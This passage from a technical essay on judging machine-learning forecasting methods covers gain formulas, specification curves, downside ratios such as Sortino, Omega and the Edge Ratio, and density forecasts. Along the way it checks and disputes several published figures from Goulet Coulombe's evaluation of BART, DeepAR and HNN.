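Liu and colleagues allow analysts to look at the results, discard models that fit poorly and revise the list of options, but only until they begin to draw conclusions. A forecasting test probably needs a stricter rule that lets analysts discard configurations only if they perform poorly on the fitting data. Discarding them for large out-of-sample errors would repeat the selection that makes published averages too high.

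### Three ways to calculate a gain

The error ratio r is the method's error divided by the benchmark's. Three common formulas convert r into a percentage gain, and they give similar results only when r is close to 1.

| Error ratio r | 100 × (1 − r) | 100 × (1/r − 1) | −100 × ln r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (error halved) | 50 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.1 | −10 | −9 | −10 |
| 2 (error doubled) | −100 | −50 | −69 |
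| Average of halved and doubled | −25 | 25 | 0 |

A method that halves the error in one setting and doubles it in another therefore has an average gain of −25%, +25% or zero, depending on the formula. The formula can also change which method has the higher average gain. If method A has error ratios of 0.5 and 1.4 in two settings and method B has 0.9 in both, the average gains are 5% for A and 10% for B under 1 − r, but 36% for A and 11% for B under 1/r − 1.

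A paper's formula for the gain is not always clear. Goulet Coulombe defines the gain as 1 − r and gives an error ratio of 0.90 as an example of a 10% gain. But the paper's average gain of 10.6% for BART matches its error ratios only under 1/r − 1. The same twenty ratios average 8.8% under 1 − r and 9.6 under the log formula. The difference is small because BART did well in nearly every setting. The choice of formula would matter much more for the ordinary neural network, whose error ratio for unemployment four quarters ahead over 2007–2022 was 2.20. That is a loss of 120% under 1 − r and 55% under 1/r − 1.

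The most useful formula for judging how badly a method can fail is 1 − r, the share of the benchmark's error that the method removes, because it puts no limit on how large a loss can be. Under 1/r − 1, a loss can never reach 100%, so the worst failures look milder than they are. That formula is useful for calculating how much the error would grow if a current user of the method went back to the benchmark.

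The log gain is the best choice for averaging across settings and for regressions, since it treats halving and doubling as equal and opposite. It also has the advantage that the benchmark cancels out when comparing two methods:

ln(benchmark error ÷ A's error) − ln(benchmark error ÷ B's error) = ln(B's error ÷ A's error)

The average log gain therefore ranks A and B in the same order whatever the benchmark, unlike the other two measures. However, it gives a large failure less weight than 1 − r does. An adopter can reasonably calculate both, using the log gain to see where the gains come from and 1 − r to decide whether the failures are tolerable.

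The gain also depends on whether r compares squared errors or their square roots. For GDP growth one quarter ahead over 2007–2019, Goulet Coulombe reports that kernel ridge regression had an RMSE 16% below the autoregression's. That is a 29% gain in squared error, because 0.84² is about 0.71.

None of these formulas works for log scores, which can be zero or negative, but the difference between two log scores can be interpreted. For unemployment one quarter ahead over 2007–2019, BART's log score was 2.05 worse than that of the best autoregression. This means the autoregression gave the actual outcomes a probability density about eight times as high as BART did, as a geometric average.

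### Gains on single series

Percentage gains can vary widely when each one comes from a single short series. Goulet Coulombe calculated them for the 48,000 monthly series of the M4 competition, a large public forecasting contest. The winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had an average gain of 11.6% over a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, measured by MASE, but the standard deviation of its gains across series was 71 percentage points.

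Much of this spread comes from the denominator of r, the benchmark's error. If the benchmark happens to forecast one series almost perfectly, missing by 1 unit on average while the method misses by 4, the gain measured as 1 − r is −300%. The method would need perfect forecasts on three other series to bring its average gain back to zero. Gains can't exceed 100% but losses have no limit, so the distribution is lopsided. The M4 winner's results fit this pattern. Its average gain was positive, but its summary ratios imply that the root mean square of its losses, counting gains as zero, was about 58 points, compared with about 43 for its gains, counting losses as zero.

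The average is precise because it covers so many series. If the series were independent, its standard error would be about a third of a percentage point. A retailer with thousands of products can therefore take the 11.6% fairly seriously, but someone with one series learns little from it about their own.

One remedy is to add up the scaled errors of a group of similar series before dividing, so that a lucky benchmark forecast on one series can't dominate the result. Pooling can hide a failure on an individual series that matters, so it makes sense to also report the median gain and the share of series on which the method wins. *ModelRadar* uses that share because outliers affect it less than they affect an average, but it doesn't measure the size of the losses. Where the benchmark's error is exactly zero, as can happen with a product that rarely sells, the ratio is undefined and pooling is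 the only option.

### How much the modelling choices matter

Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024), in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, built one of the largest grids of this kind. They looked at published studies that use machine learning to predict which stocks will do better than others, and found seven choices on which the studies differ:

- the algorithm
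- the target variable, such as the return relative to the market or to safe debt
- whether to convert the target into categories
- whether to use a predictor before the paper that introduced it came out
- whether to select predictors beforehand
- whether the fitting window expands or rolls forward
- which stocks to include in the fitting data

Chen and colleagues fitted 1,056 models to US stocks, one for each combination of eleven algorithms, one choice with three options and five choices with two. For each model, they formed a portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the tenth with the lowest.

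The average portfolio return ranged from 0.13% to 1.98% a month. According to Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, $1 invested in 1987 would have become $0.94 by 2021 under the worst design and $2,652 under the best. These returns are hypothetical and ignore trading costs, as noted in *Better by design* from Robeco, an asset manager that employs one of the researchers.

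A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the same analysis used a different sample. Economists use the term "non-standard error" for how much it varies when researchers make different reasonable choices with the same data. Chen and colleagues found that the non-standard error was 1.59 times the standard error. They list other financial studies with ratios between 1.06 and 1.60, and Lalwani and colleagues, who compared 1,152 strategies, found a ratio of 1.99. If the two sources of uncertainty were independent, a ratio of 1.59 would make the total uncertainty about a design picked at random nearly 1.9 times the standard error papers normally report.

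The range from 0.13% to 1.98% should be treated with more caution than the ratio. The best of 1,056 designs was probably lucky as well as good, so an adopter who copies it should expect less than 1.98%. Part of the range also comes from letting models use predictors that had not yet been published, which investors at the time could hardly have known. According to Quantpedia, restricting the models to already published predictors lowered the average return by 0.52 percentage points a month, and the best design did not have this restriction. Using an expanding window instead of a rolling one, a choice investors did have, added only 0.20 points. The selection of predictors and of stocks for the fitting data made little difference.

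The grid also shows why studies disagree about machine learning. Chen and colleagues found that non-linear models significantly outperformed linear regression only when the target was the return relative to the market, when the target was a continuous number instead of a category, or when the fitting window expanded. A study that used these settings would report a clear advantage for machine learning, while a study of the same stocks with other settings might find none.

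Quantpedia's *Getting the Target Right in Return Prediction* describes another study in which the form of the target had a large effect. Cakici and Zaremba analyzed more than 80,000 stocks in 35 markets. Among large companies, models trained to predict each stock's rank produced roughly twice the returns of models trained on raw returns.

Stock returns are mostly noise, so these ratios may not apply to GDP or electricity demand. But the studies show that someone who changes several details of a published method is in effect using an untested one.

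### Reading a specification curve

A specification curve shows the results for every setting in a grid on one chart. The analyst sorts the settings from the worst result to the best and plots them as a curve, with rows of marks underneath to show which options each setting used. The table below does the same for an invented example with two targets, two horizons and two fitting windows. The gains are log gains.

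| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain** | −30 | −12 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| GDP growth | | | ● | | ● | ● | | ● |
| Inflation | ● | ● | | ● | | | ● | |
| 1 quarter ahead | | | | ● | | ● | ● | ● |
| 4 quarters ahead | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | | |
| All past data | ● | | | ● | ● | | | ● |
| Latest 15 years | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | |

The method beats the benchmark in five of the eight settings and its median gain is 3, but its average gain is −2. The losses are larger than the gains, so the left end of the curve is much steeper than the right. All three losses are at the four-quarter horizon, and the two largest are for inflation. The marks for the fitting windows are scattered along both rows, so the window seems to have no consistent effect.

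Suppose the published paper tested only setting 8, the best of the eight, which forecasts GDP growth one quarter ahead with all past data. An adopter who changed one choice at a time from there would find gains of 1 for inflation, 5 for the longer horizon and 6 for the shorter window, so the method would look safe. The loss of 30 appears only when the target and the horizon change together.

*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) presents 200 estimates of one coefficient from different combinations of controls, samples and weights. The estimates range from −1.513 to 0.097, with a median of −0.533, and 198 are negative. The researchers' declared main estimate, −0.474, is at the 62nd percentile, so it is not extreme. For a forecasting method, the equivalent check is to find where the inventors' own setting falls on the curve. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) makes this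 easy to see by dividing every estimate by the published one. It also marks only the three choices that most often overturn the result, which keeps a large chart readable.

The share of settings with a gain is not the probability that the next user will see a gain. Saraceno and Calcagnì do not treat the settings as a random sample of possible analyses, and the settings share much of their data, so a bad year can affect dozens of them at once. For similar reasons, the researchers who had 200 estimates chose not to count how many were statistically significant. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) accepts the curve as a description of how sensitive a result is, but criticises the formal test of the median effect that sometimes accompanies it.

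### Working out which choices produce the gains

The simplest way to attribute gains to choices is to average them by option, as *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) does for several design choices. In the invented example, the average gain is 6 at one quarter and −10 at four quarters. A regression does this for all the choices at once, and it still works when some combinations are missing from the grid and simple averages would mislead. Fitting one to the eight gains gives:

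gain = 11 − 16 × (4 quarters ahead) − 13 × (inflation) + 3 × (latest 15 years)

Each bracket is 1 if the setting has that feature and 0 if not. The longer horizon lowers the gain by 16 points on average, and switching from GDP growth to inflation lowers it by 13. For inflation four quarters ahead with all past data, the regression predicts 11 − 16 − 13 = −18, but the actual gain was −30. The prediction is wrong because the regression uses the same horizon effect for both targets, while the longer horizon lowers the gain by 7 points for GDP growth and 25 for inflation. The window coefficient also combines different effects for the two targets, since the shorter window raises the gain by 12 points for inflation and lowers it by 6 for GDP growth.

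Adding a term for the combination of inflation and the longer horizon would improve the fit, but with eight settings, a few terms can fit the data perfectly and teach us nothing. This kind of regression helps find the choices that matter on average. The adopter should still look at the worst individual settings, because an additive regression tends to understate how badly the method does when two unfavourable features make each other worse.

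Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, applied the idea to the features of the methods. They forecast five monthly US series, including industrial production, unemployment and inflation, at horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months over a test period from 1980 to 2017. Their 46 models differed in whether they allowed non-linear relationships, how they limited overfitting, how their settings were chosen, which loss was minimised during fitting, and whether they used many predictors or only the target's own past.

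To make the series comparable, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues converted each squared error into an R², here one minus the ratio of the squared error to the target's variance. They then regressed R² on the models' features, with a separate constant for every combination of target, horizon and date. The constant accounts for how hard that month was to forecast, so each coefficient compares models forecasting the same outcome. To isolate one feature, they compared only models that were identical except for that feature.

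Non-linearity helped most, raising R² by up to 0.23. The gains were significant at every horizon for industrial production and for the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and in most cases for the other three series. Using many predictors also helped, and the gain tended to grow with the horizon, but it made housing forecasts worse over the last twenty years of the test. Methods that keep only a few predictors sometimes lowered R² by as much as 0.20 compared with a standard factor model.

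The approach also showed why support vector regression, a method that ignores small errors when fitting, forecast well in these tests. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared it with kernel ridge regression, which is similar but uses the ordinary squared loss. They found that support vector regression did well because it is non-linear, and that its unusual loss generally made the forecasts worse.

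The comparison's non-linear models were mainly random forests and kernel methods, and its data ended before the pandemic. It did not include the ordinary neural network that forecast GDP so badly after 2020, so its finding that non-linearity helps is not evidence that such a network is safe.

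## Scoring the downside across settings

Once the adopter has each method's gain in every setting of the grid, they need a way to compare the methods. Goulet Coulombe applies the measures investors use to judge a fund by its losses as well as its average return, treating the gain in each setting as a return.

### The worst setting, the share lost and a low percentile

Three simple measures of the downside can be calculated without any theory. The worst result is the method's smallest gain over the benchmark in any setting. The share of settings lost is the proportion in which the method did worse than the benchmark. A low percentile, such as the 10th, is the gain that the method fell short of in only a tenth of settings. In the invented comparison, method A never did worse than the benchmark, while method B did so in one of six settings, by 45%.

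Adding settings can never improve the worst result, so a method tested in 200 settings will usually look riskier than one tested in ten. Worst results are fairly compared only between methods tested in the same settings. The share of settings lost counts a 0.1% loss the same as a 45% loss. The percentile is steadier than the worst result, but it ignores how bad the results below it are, and with only six settings the two are the same.

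### Ratios of average gain to risk

Write R₁ to R_N for a method's gains in N settings and R̄ for their average. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by the standard deviation of the gains:

Sharpe = R̄ ÷ s, where s = √( Σ (R − R̄)² ÷ (N − 1) )

The Sharpe ratio counts unusually large gains as risk, though few users of forecasts would mind that sort of variation. If A's gain of 7 in one setting had been 37, its average gain would have doubled to 10, but its Sharpe ratio would have fallen from 3.5 to 0.75.

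The Sortino ratio counts only the losses. It divides the average gain by the downside deviation d, which treats every positive gain as zero:

Sortino = R̄ ÷ d, where d = √( (1/N) Σ min(R, 0)² )

For method B, d = √(45² ÷ 6) = 18.4, so the Sortino ratio is 5 ÷ 18.4 = 0.27. Method A has no losses, so its d is zero and its ratio is infinite. The documentation of macroforecast, a Python package that implements these measures, specifies infinity in that case. An infinite ratio from six settings mostly means that they were too few to find a loss.

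The Omega ratio is the total of the gains divided by the total of the losses:

Omega = Σ max(R, 0) ÷ Σ max(−R, 0)

B's Omega ratio is 75 ÷ 45 = 1.67. An Omega ratio above 1 always means the average gain is positive, so only its size adds information. Unlike the Sortino ratio, it doesn't square the losses, so it doesn't depend on how concentrated they are. If B's 45 points of loss had fallen evenly on three of the six settings, with the same total gains, its Omega ratio would still be 1.67 but its Sortino ratio would rise to 0.47. The Sortino ratio is better for a user who can absorb small losses but not a large one.

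### BART and DeepAR over twenty settings

Goulet Coulombe applies the ratios to the twenty settings of the US macroeconomic exercise. The table gives error ratios for BART, DeepAR and HNN. DeepAR, Amazon's neural network, forecasts a series from its own past and estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts. Goulet Coulombe designed HNN, the Hemisphere Neural Network, with Frenette and Klieber.

| Target and horizon | BART, to 2019 | BART, to 2022 | DeepAR, to 2019 | DeepAR, to 2022 | HNN, to 2019 | HNN, to 2022 |
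|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GDP growth, 4 quarters | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
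| S&P 500 return, 1 quarter | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| S&P 500 return, 4 quarters | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Housing starts, 1 quarter | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Housing starts, 4 quarters | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

BART gains 10.6% on average and DeepAR 3.8% when the gain is calculated as 1/r − 1, the version that matches the published averages. BART loses in one setting, inflation one quarter ahead up to 2019, where its gain is −6.5%. DeepAR loses in nine settings, but its worst loss is also 6.5%, so the worst setting alone doesn't distinguish the two methods.

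The published Sortino ratios are 1.62 for BART and 0.91 for DeepAR. The published formula gives very different results on the same gains. BART's only loss is 6.54, so:

d = √(6.54² ÷ 20) = 1.46, and the Sortino ratio is 10.6 ÷ 1.46 = 7.3

DeepAR's nine squared losses add up to 156.9, so:

d = √(156.9 ÷ 20) = 2.80, and the Sortino ratio is 3.8 ÷ 2.80 = 1.4

The published numbers can be reproduced only by dividing the sum of squared losses by the number of losing settings instead of by 20. For BART, this gives d = 6.54 and a ratio of 10.6 ÷ 6.54 = 1.62. For DeepAR, d = √(156.9 ÷ 9) = 4.17 and the ratio is 0.91. The same is true of HNN, which loses in three settings. Its ratio is 1.62 when the sum is divided by 3 and 4.2 under the printed formula.

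These calculations use error ratios rounded to two decimals. Rounding matters most for BART, whose downside comes from a single ratio, 1.07. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 1.065 to 1.075, which would put BART's Sortino ratio between 6.8 and 7.8. Rounding can't explain the gap between 7.3 and 1.62.

| | BART | HNN | DeepAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain (%) | 10.6 | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Settings lost, out of 20 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
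| Worst setting (%) | −6.5 | −12.3 | −6.5 |
| 10th percentile, the second-worst setting (%) | 1.0 | −2.9 | −5.7 |
| Sharpe ratio, published | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Sortino ratio, published | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.91 |
| Sortino ratio, from the printed formula | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Omega ratio, published | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Omega ratio, from the printed formula | 33 | 16 | 3.3 |

Averaging over only the losing settings measures the typical size of a loss but not how often losses happen. A method that loses 6.5% in one setting out of twenty gets the same downside deviation as one that loses 6.5% in each of ten out of twenty.

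Using only the losing settings in the denominator can even raise a method's Sortino ratio when the method does worse. Suppose BART's 1% gain for housing starts four quarters ahead had been a 1% loss. Its average gain would fall slightly, to 10.5%. But the losses would now be 6.5% and 1.0%, and their root mean square would be 4.7%, so the Sortino ratio would rise from 1.62 to 2.25. Under the printed formula, the ratio would fall from 7.3 to 7.1, as it should.

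BART has a better downside than HNN on point forecasts, though its average gain is about one percentage point smaller. HNN loses three times as often, and its worst loss is nearly twice as large. From the same figures, Goulet Coulombe reads the tie at 1.62 as a sign that the two are equally exposed to bad outcomes.

A reader who knows how many settings a method lost can convert the losing-settings ratio into the other version by multiplying it by √(N ÷ number of losses). For BART, the converted ratio is 1.62 × √20. If the M4 figures came from the same calculation, the contest winner's downside of about 58 points covers only the series on which it lost, and its downside over all series was smaller.

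The published Omega ratios don't match the printed formula either. BART's gains add up to 219.0 and its losses to 6.5, a ratio of about 33, but the published ratio is 2.4. DeepAR's gains add up to 109.7 and its losses to 33.3, a ratio of 3.3, but the published ratio is 1.7. Dividing the average gain in winning settings by the average loss in losing settings doesn't reproduce the published ratios, since it gives 1.8 for BART and 2.7 for DeepAR. An adopter should calculate Omega from the error ratios instead of using the published column.

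The choice of gain formula changes the size of the Sortino ratios but not the order of the models. When the gain is defined as 1 − r, the ratios are 5.6 for BART, 2.9 for HNN and 1.0 for DeepAR.

### How far to trust a ratio built on one loss

BART's ratio of 7.3 depends entirely on one inflation setting. Without that setting the ratio would be infinite, and with one more loss of 15% it would drop to about 2.7. No ratio can reflect failures that weren't in the grid. For a grid of this size, a list of the losing settings is more useful than any of the ratios.

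The twenty settings also overlap, because the evaluation period ending in 2022 contains every quarter of the one ending in 2019. Each pair of columns in the table therefore mostly repeats the same forecasts. BART's record is closer to ten combinations of target and horizon, with a loss on one of them in one of the two periods.

A threshold other than zero can make the ratios more relevant to a real decision. Replacing a working system costs money, so a method that beats the benchmark by 1% may not be worth adopting. macroforecast lets the user set a minimum gain, which it subtracts from every gain before calculating the Sortino ratio. With a minimum of 3%, BART's ratio falls from 7.3 to 3.4 and HNN's from 4.2 to 2.3. DeepAR's falls from 1.4 to 0.2 because its average gain is barely above the minimum.

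The Sharpe and Sortino ratios also become misleading when the average gain is negative. Dividing a negative number by a larger risk brings it closer to zero, so a riskier method can get the better score. This happened in Goulet Coulombe's separate quarterly exercise, for unemployment two quarters ahead after the pandemic. The factor model's squared error was 3.9 times the autoregression's, and its Sortino ratio was −1.19. Boosted trees had a squared error 8.5 times the autoregression's but a better Sortino ratio, −0.79. The average gain and the result in the worst setting are better ways to rank methods whose average gain is negative.

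### Gains in time order

The measures so far ignore order, which is right for settings, because unemployment does not come before or after inflation. Gains by quarter do have an order, and a run of bad quarters can do more harm than the same losses spread out. Maximum drawdown measures the worst run. Add up the gains from the start, note the highest total so far (counting the starting point as zero), and find the largest fall from that peak:

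Maximum drawdown = largest value of (highest running total so far − current running total)

Suppose a method's gains over five quarters are 2, 2, −1, −1 and −1. The running total climbs to 4 and then drops to 1, so the maximum drawdown is 3. If the same gains arrive in the order −1, 2, −1, 2, −1, the total never falls by more than 1. The average gain, Sortino ratio and Omega ratio are the same in both cases. If someone computed maximum drawdown across a list of settings, the result would depend on how they had sorted the list.

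The macroforecast software, unlike the paper, reports drawdowns as negative numbers, and its documented formula measures the fall from the highest running total without including the starting zero. With gains of −3 and then 1, that formula gives a drawdown of zero, while the paper's gives 3. A method that fails as soon as a user adopts it would therefore look safe under macroforecast's formula.

### The link to the Diebold-Mariano test

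Many forecasting papers report the Diebold-Mariano test, which asks whether a method's average gain over time could be due to chance. Let rₜ be the benchmark's squared error minus the method's in period t, r̄ its average, and T the number of periods. The test statistic is:

DM = r̄ ÷ √(V ÷ T)

V is the long-run variance, meaning the variance of the gains plus twice the covariances between gains in nearby periods. If the gains in different periods are unrelated, those covariances are zero, V is just the variance s², and

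DM = √T × r̄ ÷ s = √T × Sharpe

A Sharpe ratio over time and a Diebold-Mariano statistic should contain the same information when the sample size is known. Readers of a paper that reports only the test could then work out how steady the gains were.

Multiplying the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of quarters does not reproduce the test statistics in Goulet Coulombe's own tables. For GDP growth one quarter ahead over 51 quarters to 2019, kernel ridge regression has a Sharpe ratio of 0.44. Multiplying by √51 gives 3.1, but the reported test statistic is 1.41. For the professional forecasters, the formula gives 3.4, but the reported statistic is 1.56. Most of the other methods for that target also have Sharpe ratios about twice as large as their test statistics imply.

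Correlation between neighbouring quarters would lower the test statistic only slightly in this case. For kernel ridge regression the correlation is 0.15, which would reduce the statistic from 3.1 to about 2.7 if it faded steadily with distance. The gap between 3.1 and 1.41 matters because 3.1 would be strong evidence of a real gain, while 1.41 is below the usual 5% threshold of 1.96. Until someone explains the gap, it is safer not to convert one figure into the other.

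The test also gives weaker evidence against a method whose losses come in one long stretch than against one whose equally large losses come at random times. The long stretch increases V, which brings a negative statistic closer to zero. Yet a long stretch of poor forecasts is probably worse for anyone relying on them.

The link between a Sharpe ratio and a t-statistic also fails across settings, because it assumes unrelated observations and the twenty settings share most of their data. Multiplying BART's Sharpe ratio of 0.97 by √20 gives 4.3, which would wrongly look like overwhelming evidence.

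### Density forecasts

All the BART results so far concern point forecasts. Goulet Coulombe also scores the full probability distributions, using the log score, and the ranking changes completely. The published average gains on the two measures are:

| | Point forecasts (RMSE) | Density forecasts (log score) |
|---|---|---|
| HNN | 11.8 | 17.1 |
| BART | 10.6 | −47.7 |
| DeepAR | 3.8 | −99.7 |

The paper describes both columns as percentage improvements. Percentages of log scores have no clear meaning, so the signs in the last column matter more than the sizes. Differences between log scores are easier to interpret. Lower scores are better, and a score lower by 1 means the forecast put 2.7 times as much probability density on the actual outcomes.

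BART's log score was better than the best autoregression's in all four GDP settings and worse in all eight unemployment and inflation settings. The three largest losses, far larger than the rest, were about 2 units each. They came from forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead in both periods and inflation one quarter ahead in the period to 2022. In that inflation setting, BART's RMSE was 4% below the benchmark's, but the best autoregression assigned about 7.5 times as much density to the outcomes as BART did.

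DeepAR has more extreme cases. For GDP growth four quarters ahead to 2022, its RMSE was 1% below the benchmark's. Its log score, where lower is better, was 1.27 against −3.05 for the best autoregression, so the autoregression gave the outcomes about 75 times as much density. Someone who wanted only a point forecast of GDP growth would hardly have noticed a difference between the two methods, but DeepAR would have badly misled someone who needed the probability of a recession.

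The problem also occurs outside US data. In 2023 slides on HNN, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues show results for euro-area industrial production six steps ahead. BART's RMSE was 13% below the benchmark's up to 2019, but its log score, where lower is better, was above 10, compared with −4.31 for the best autoregression. BART therefore put less than a millionth as much density on what happened as the autoregression did. An average over settings is of little use when a single setting can be this bad, so the median gain and a list of failures are better summaries for density forecasts.

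### Why HNN did better on densities

Most neural networks forecast an average and leave the uncertainty to a separate step. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues built HNN to forecast both at once. Its first layers are shared, and it then divides into two halves, one for the mean m and one for the variance v. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

Σ [ (y − m)² ÷ v + ln v ]

The first term penalises large errors, more heavily if the network predicted a small variance. The second penalises predicting a large variance all the time. For any error, the total is lowest when the predicted variance v equals the squared error, so training pushes the network to predict how wrong it will be.

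This breaks down if the network memorises the past, because a large network can fit historical data almost perfectly. Its errors are then near zero, and it can lower the total without limit by predicting almost no variance. Its density forecasts for new data would be far too confident. To prevent this, the researchers hold the average predicted variance fixed during training, at a level taken from an ordinary network's errors on data it was not fitted to. They then recalibrate the variance using HNN's own errors on left-out data. They repeat the training 1,000 times, each on 80% of the data divided into blocks of eight quarters, and average the results.

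HNN can also raise its predicted variance before a shock if leading indicators move, whereas standard volatility models mostly react to past errors. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call the first kind of forecast proactive and the second reactive, and designed HNN to produce reactive forecasts when the indicators don't help.

HNN's log scores were better than the best autoregression's by 0.18 on average over the twenty settings, equivalent to placing about a fifth more probability density on the outcomes. Four settings, GDP growth and unemployment four quarters ahead in both periods, account for about 70% of the net gain. For GDP growth at that horizon, the autoregression was a weak benchmark. Its log score up to 2019 was −3.04, while HNN and BART both scored −3.70 and a high-dimensional linear regression scored −3.59 (lower is better).

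HNN's density forecasts sometimes failed in these tests, but only mildly. HNN lost to the best autoregression in five of the twenty settings, including all four for housing starts. The worst gap was 0.40, for housing starts four quarters ahead to 2022, which is small compared with the failures of BART and DeepAR. In the euro area, HNN did worse than the best autoregression at forecasting stock returns one step ahead, on both RMSE (1.05 to 2019 and 1.07 to 2022) and the log score.

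Goulet Coulombe helped to invent HNN and wrote the paper that scores it, so a test by other researchers would carry more weight. Small changes to the network also change its results a lot. HNN-LSTM, a variant in the slides, uses layers designed to remember earlier periods. Over the period to 2022, this change improved the error ratio for inflation one quarter ahead from 1.14 to 0.93 but worsened the ratio for unemployment four quarters ahead from 0.70 to 0.90. HNN's scores therefore apply only to the exact version tested, and a version with different layers will probably fail on different targets and horizons.

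### Comparing a method with its best rival

A positive gain over an autoregression doesn't show that a method is the best one available. Goulet Coulombe's Edge Ratio replaces the fixed benchmark with whichever rival did best in each setting. The method's edge in a setting is the best rival's error minus its own. Positive edges are wins and negative edges are regrets, and with M methods in the comparison:

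Edge Ratio = (total wins ÷ total regrets) × (M − 1)

The three methods in the table of error ratios form a small pool for calculating the Edge Ratio, using gains instead of errors. HNN was the best of the three in nine settings, by a total of 73 points, and trailed the best in the other eleven by a total of 64, so its Edge Ratio is (73 ÷ 64) × 2 = 2.3. BART won ten settings by a total of 43 points and trailed by 88 in the rest, so its ratio is 0.97. DeepAR won one setting by 3 points and trailed by 225 in the rest, so its ratio is 0.03.

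The factor M − 1 is meant to make a method with no special advantage score about 1, whatever the size of the pool. Each of M equally good methods wins with probability 1/M, so its odds of winning are 1 to M − 1, and multiplying by M − 1 cancels this out. That would work if a typical win were as large as a typical regret, but a typical win is smaller because it is measured against the runner-up, while a loser may be far behind the winner.

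A simple inequality shows that 1 is too high. In any setting, only the best method has a positive edge, which equals its lead g over the runner-up. The other M − 1 methods each trail it by at least g, so their regrets add up to at least (M − 1) × g. Summed over all settings, the pool's wins multiplied by M − 1 can't exceed its regrets. The pool's Edge Ratio is therefore at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if all the losing methods tie in every setting. If the methods are equally good, each one has the same long-run ratio as the pool.

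An example gives the size of the gap. Suppose the methods' losses are independent and all follow an exponential distribution with mean 1.

1. The best rival's loss is the smallest of M − 1 exponential losses, and so is itself exponential with mean 1/(M − 1).

2. The method wins with probability 1/M. An exponential variable has no memory, so the winner's lead has the same distribution as the best rival's loss, with mean 1/(M − 1). The expected win per setting is 1/M × 1/(M − 1).

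3. The method loses with probability (M − 1)/M. By the same property, the distance by which it trails has mean 1. The expected regret per setting is (M − 1)/M.

4. Dividing the expected win by the expected regret gives 1/(M − 1)². Multiplying by M − 1 leaves 1/(M − 1).

The baseline is 1 with two methods, 0.5 with three and 0.1 with eleven. With M methods, a typical regret is M − 1 times as large as a typical win, and the correction does not account for this.

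In practice, forecast errors are correlated, since a surprise such as a financial crisis affects every method at once. If the methods share most of their error and differ only by small, independent, normally distributed amounts, the same calculation for eleven methods gives a baseline of about 0.3. The right baseline depends on the pool, but it will be well below 1 in a large one. An adopter can estimate it by simulation.

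Pool size affects how some published values should be interpreted. For GDP growth one quarter ahead up to 2019, the professional forecasters have an Edge Ratio of 0.08 in a pool of about eleven, slightly below the exponential baseline of 0.1. The M4 contest winner's ratio of 0.51 is low compared with 1, but it is probably a good score in such a large field.

Some of the published Edge Ratios can't be right under the printed formula. DeepAR has a log-score Edge Ratio of 2.10, the second highest of six methods, even though its average log-score gain is the worst. In the detailed results, it had the best log score in only one setting, inflation one quarter ahead to 2022, by 0.05. It trailed HNN by more than 6 for the S&P 500 four quarters ahead to 2019. Those two results alone mean its Edge Ratio should be below 0.05.

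The two ordinary neural networks in the same comparison make identical point forecasts and differ only in how they estimate uncertainty. Neither can beat the other on RMSE, so both should have an RMSE Edge Ratio of exactly zero, but the published value is 0.69 for each. Presumably the calculation left one out when scoring the other.

A method loses nearly all its wins when the pool also contains a near-duplicate of it, because its best rival is then almost a copy. Goulet Coulombe argues that adding near-duplicates leaves the best performance largely unchanged and that the factor M − 1 absorbs the effect, but this holds only for the other methods. An analyst who tests three slightly different random forests should therefore put only one of them in the pool.

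The Edge Ratio is a poor guide for someone who must pick a single method. A method that finishes a close second in every setting has an Edge Ratio of zero, and it may well be the safest choice available. The worst-case ratio is closer to what that user needs. It divides the method's error by the best method's error in each setting and takes the largest result:

Worst-case ratio = largest value of (method's error ÷ best method's error)

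In the pool of three, the worst-case ratio is 1.19 for BART, 1.23 for HNN and 1.27 for DeepAR. BART's worst case is forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead in the sample through 2019. Its errors there were 13% smaller than the autoregression's, but HNN's were 27% smaller, so BART's errors were 19% larger than HNN's.

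## Estimating performance in one more setting

An adopter usually wants to use a method in a setting that the published evaluation didn't cover. A bank that reads about BART's results in twenty settings may want to forecast wages in Chile, so it has to estimate the gain in an untested setting. The uncertainty of that estimate depends mainly on the number of separate targets behind the published score, which is often small.

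### Twenty settings from five targets

The twenty settings in Goulet Coulombe's exercise cover only five targets, each at two horizons in two overlapping periods. A method that does well on a target at one horizon tends to do well on it at the other.

Suppose that gains on the same target have a correlation of ρ and that gains on different targets are unrelated. With G targets and m settings for each, the average gain is then about as precise as if it came from this number of independent settings:

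G × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For five targets with four settings each, this is 8 if ρ is 0.5 and 5 if ρ is 1.

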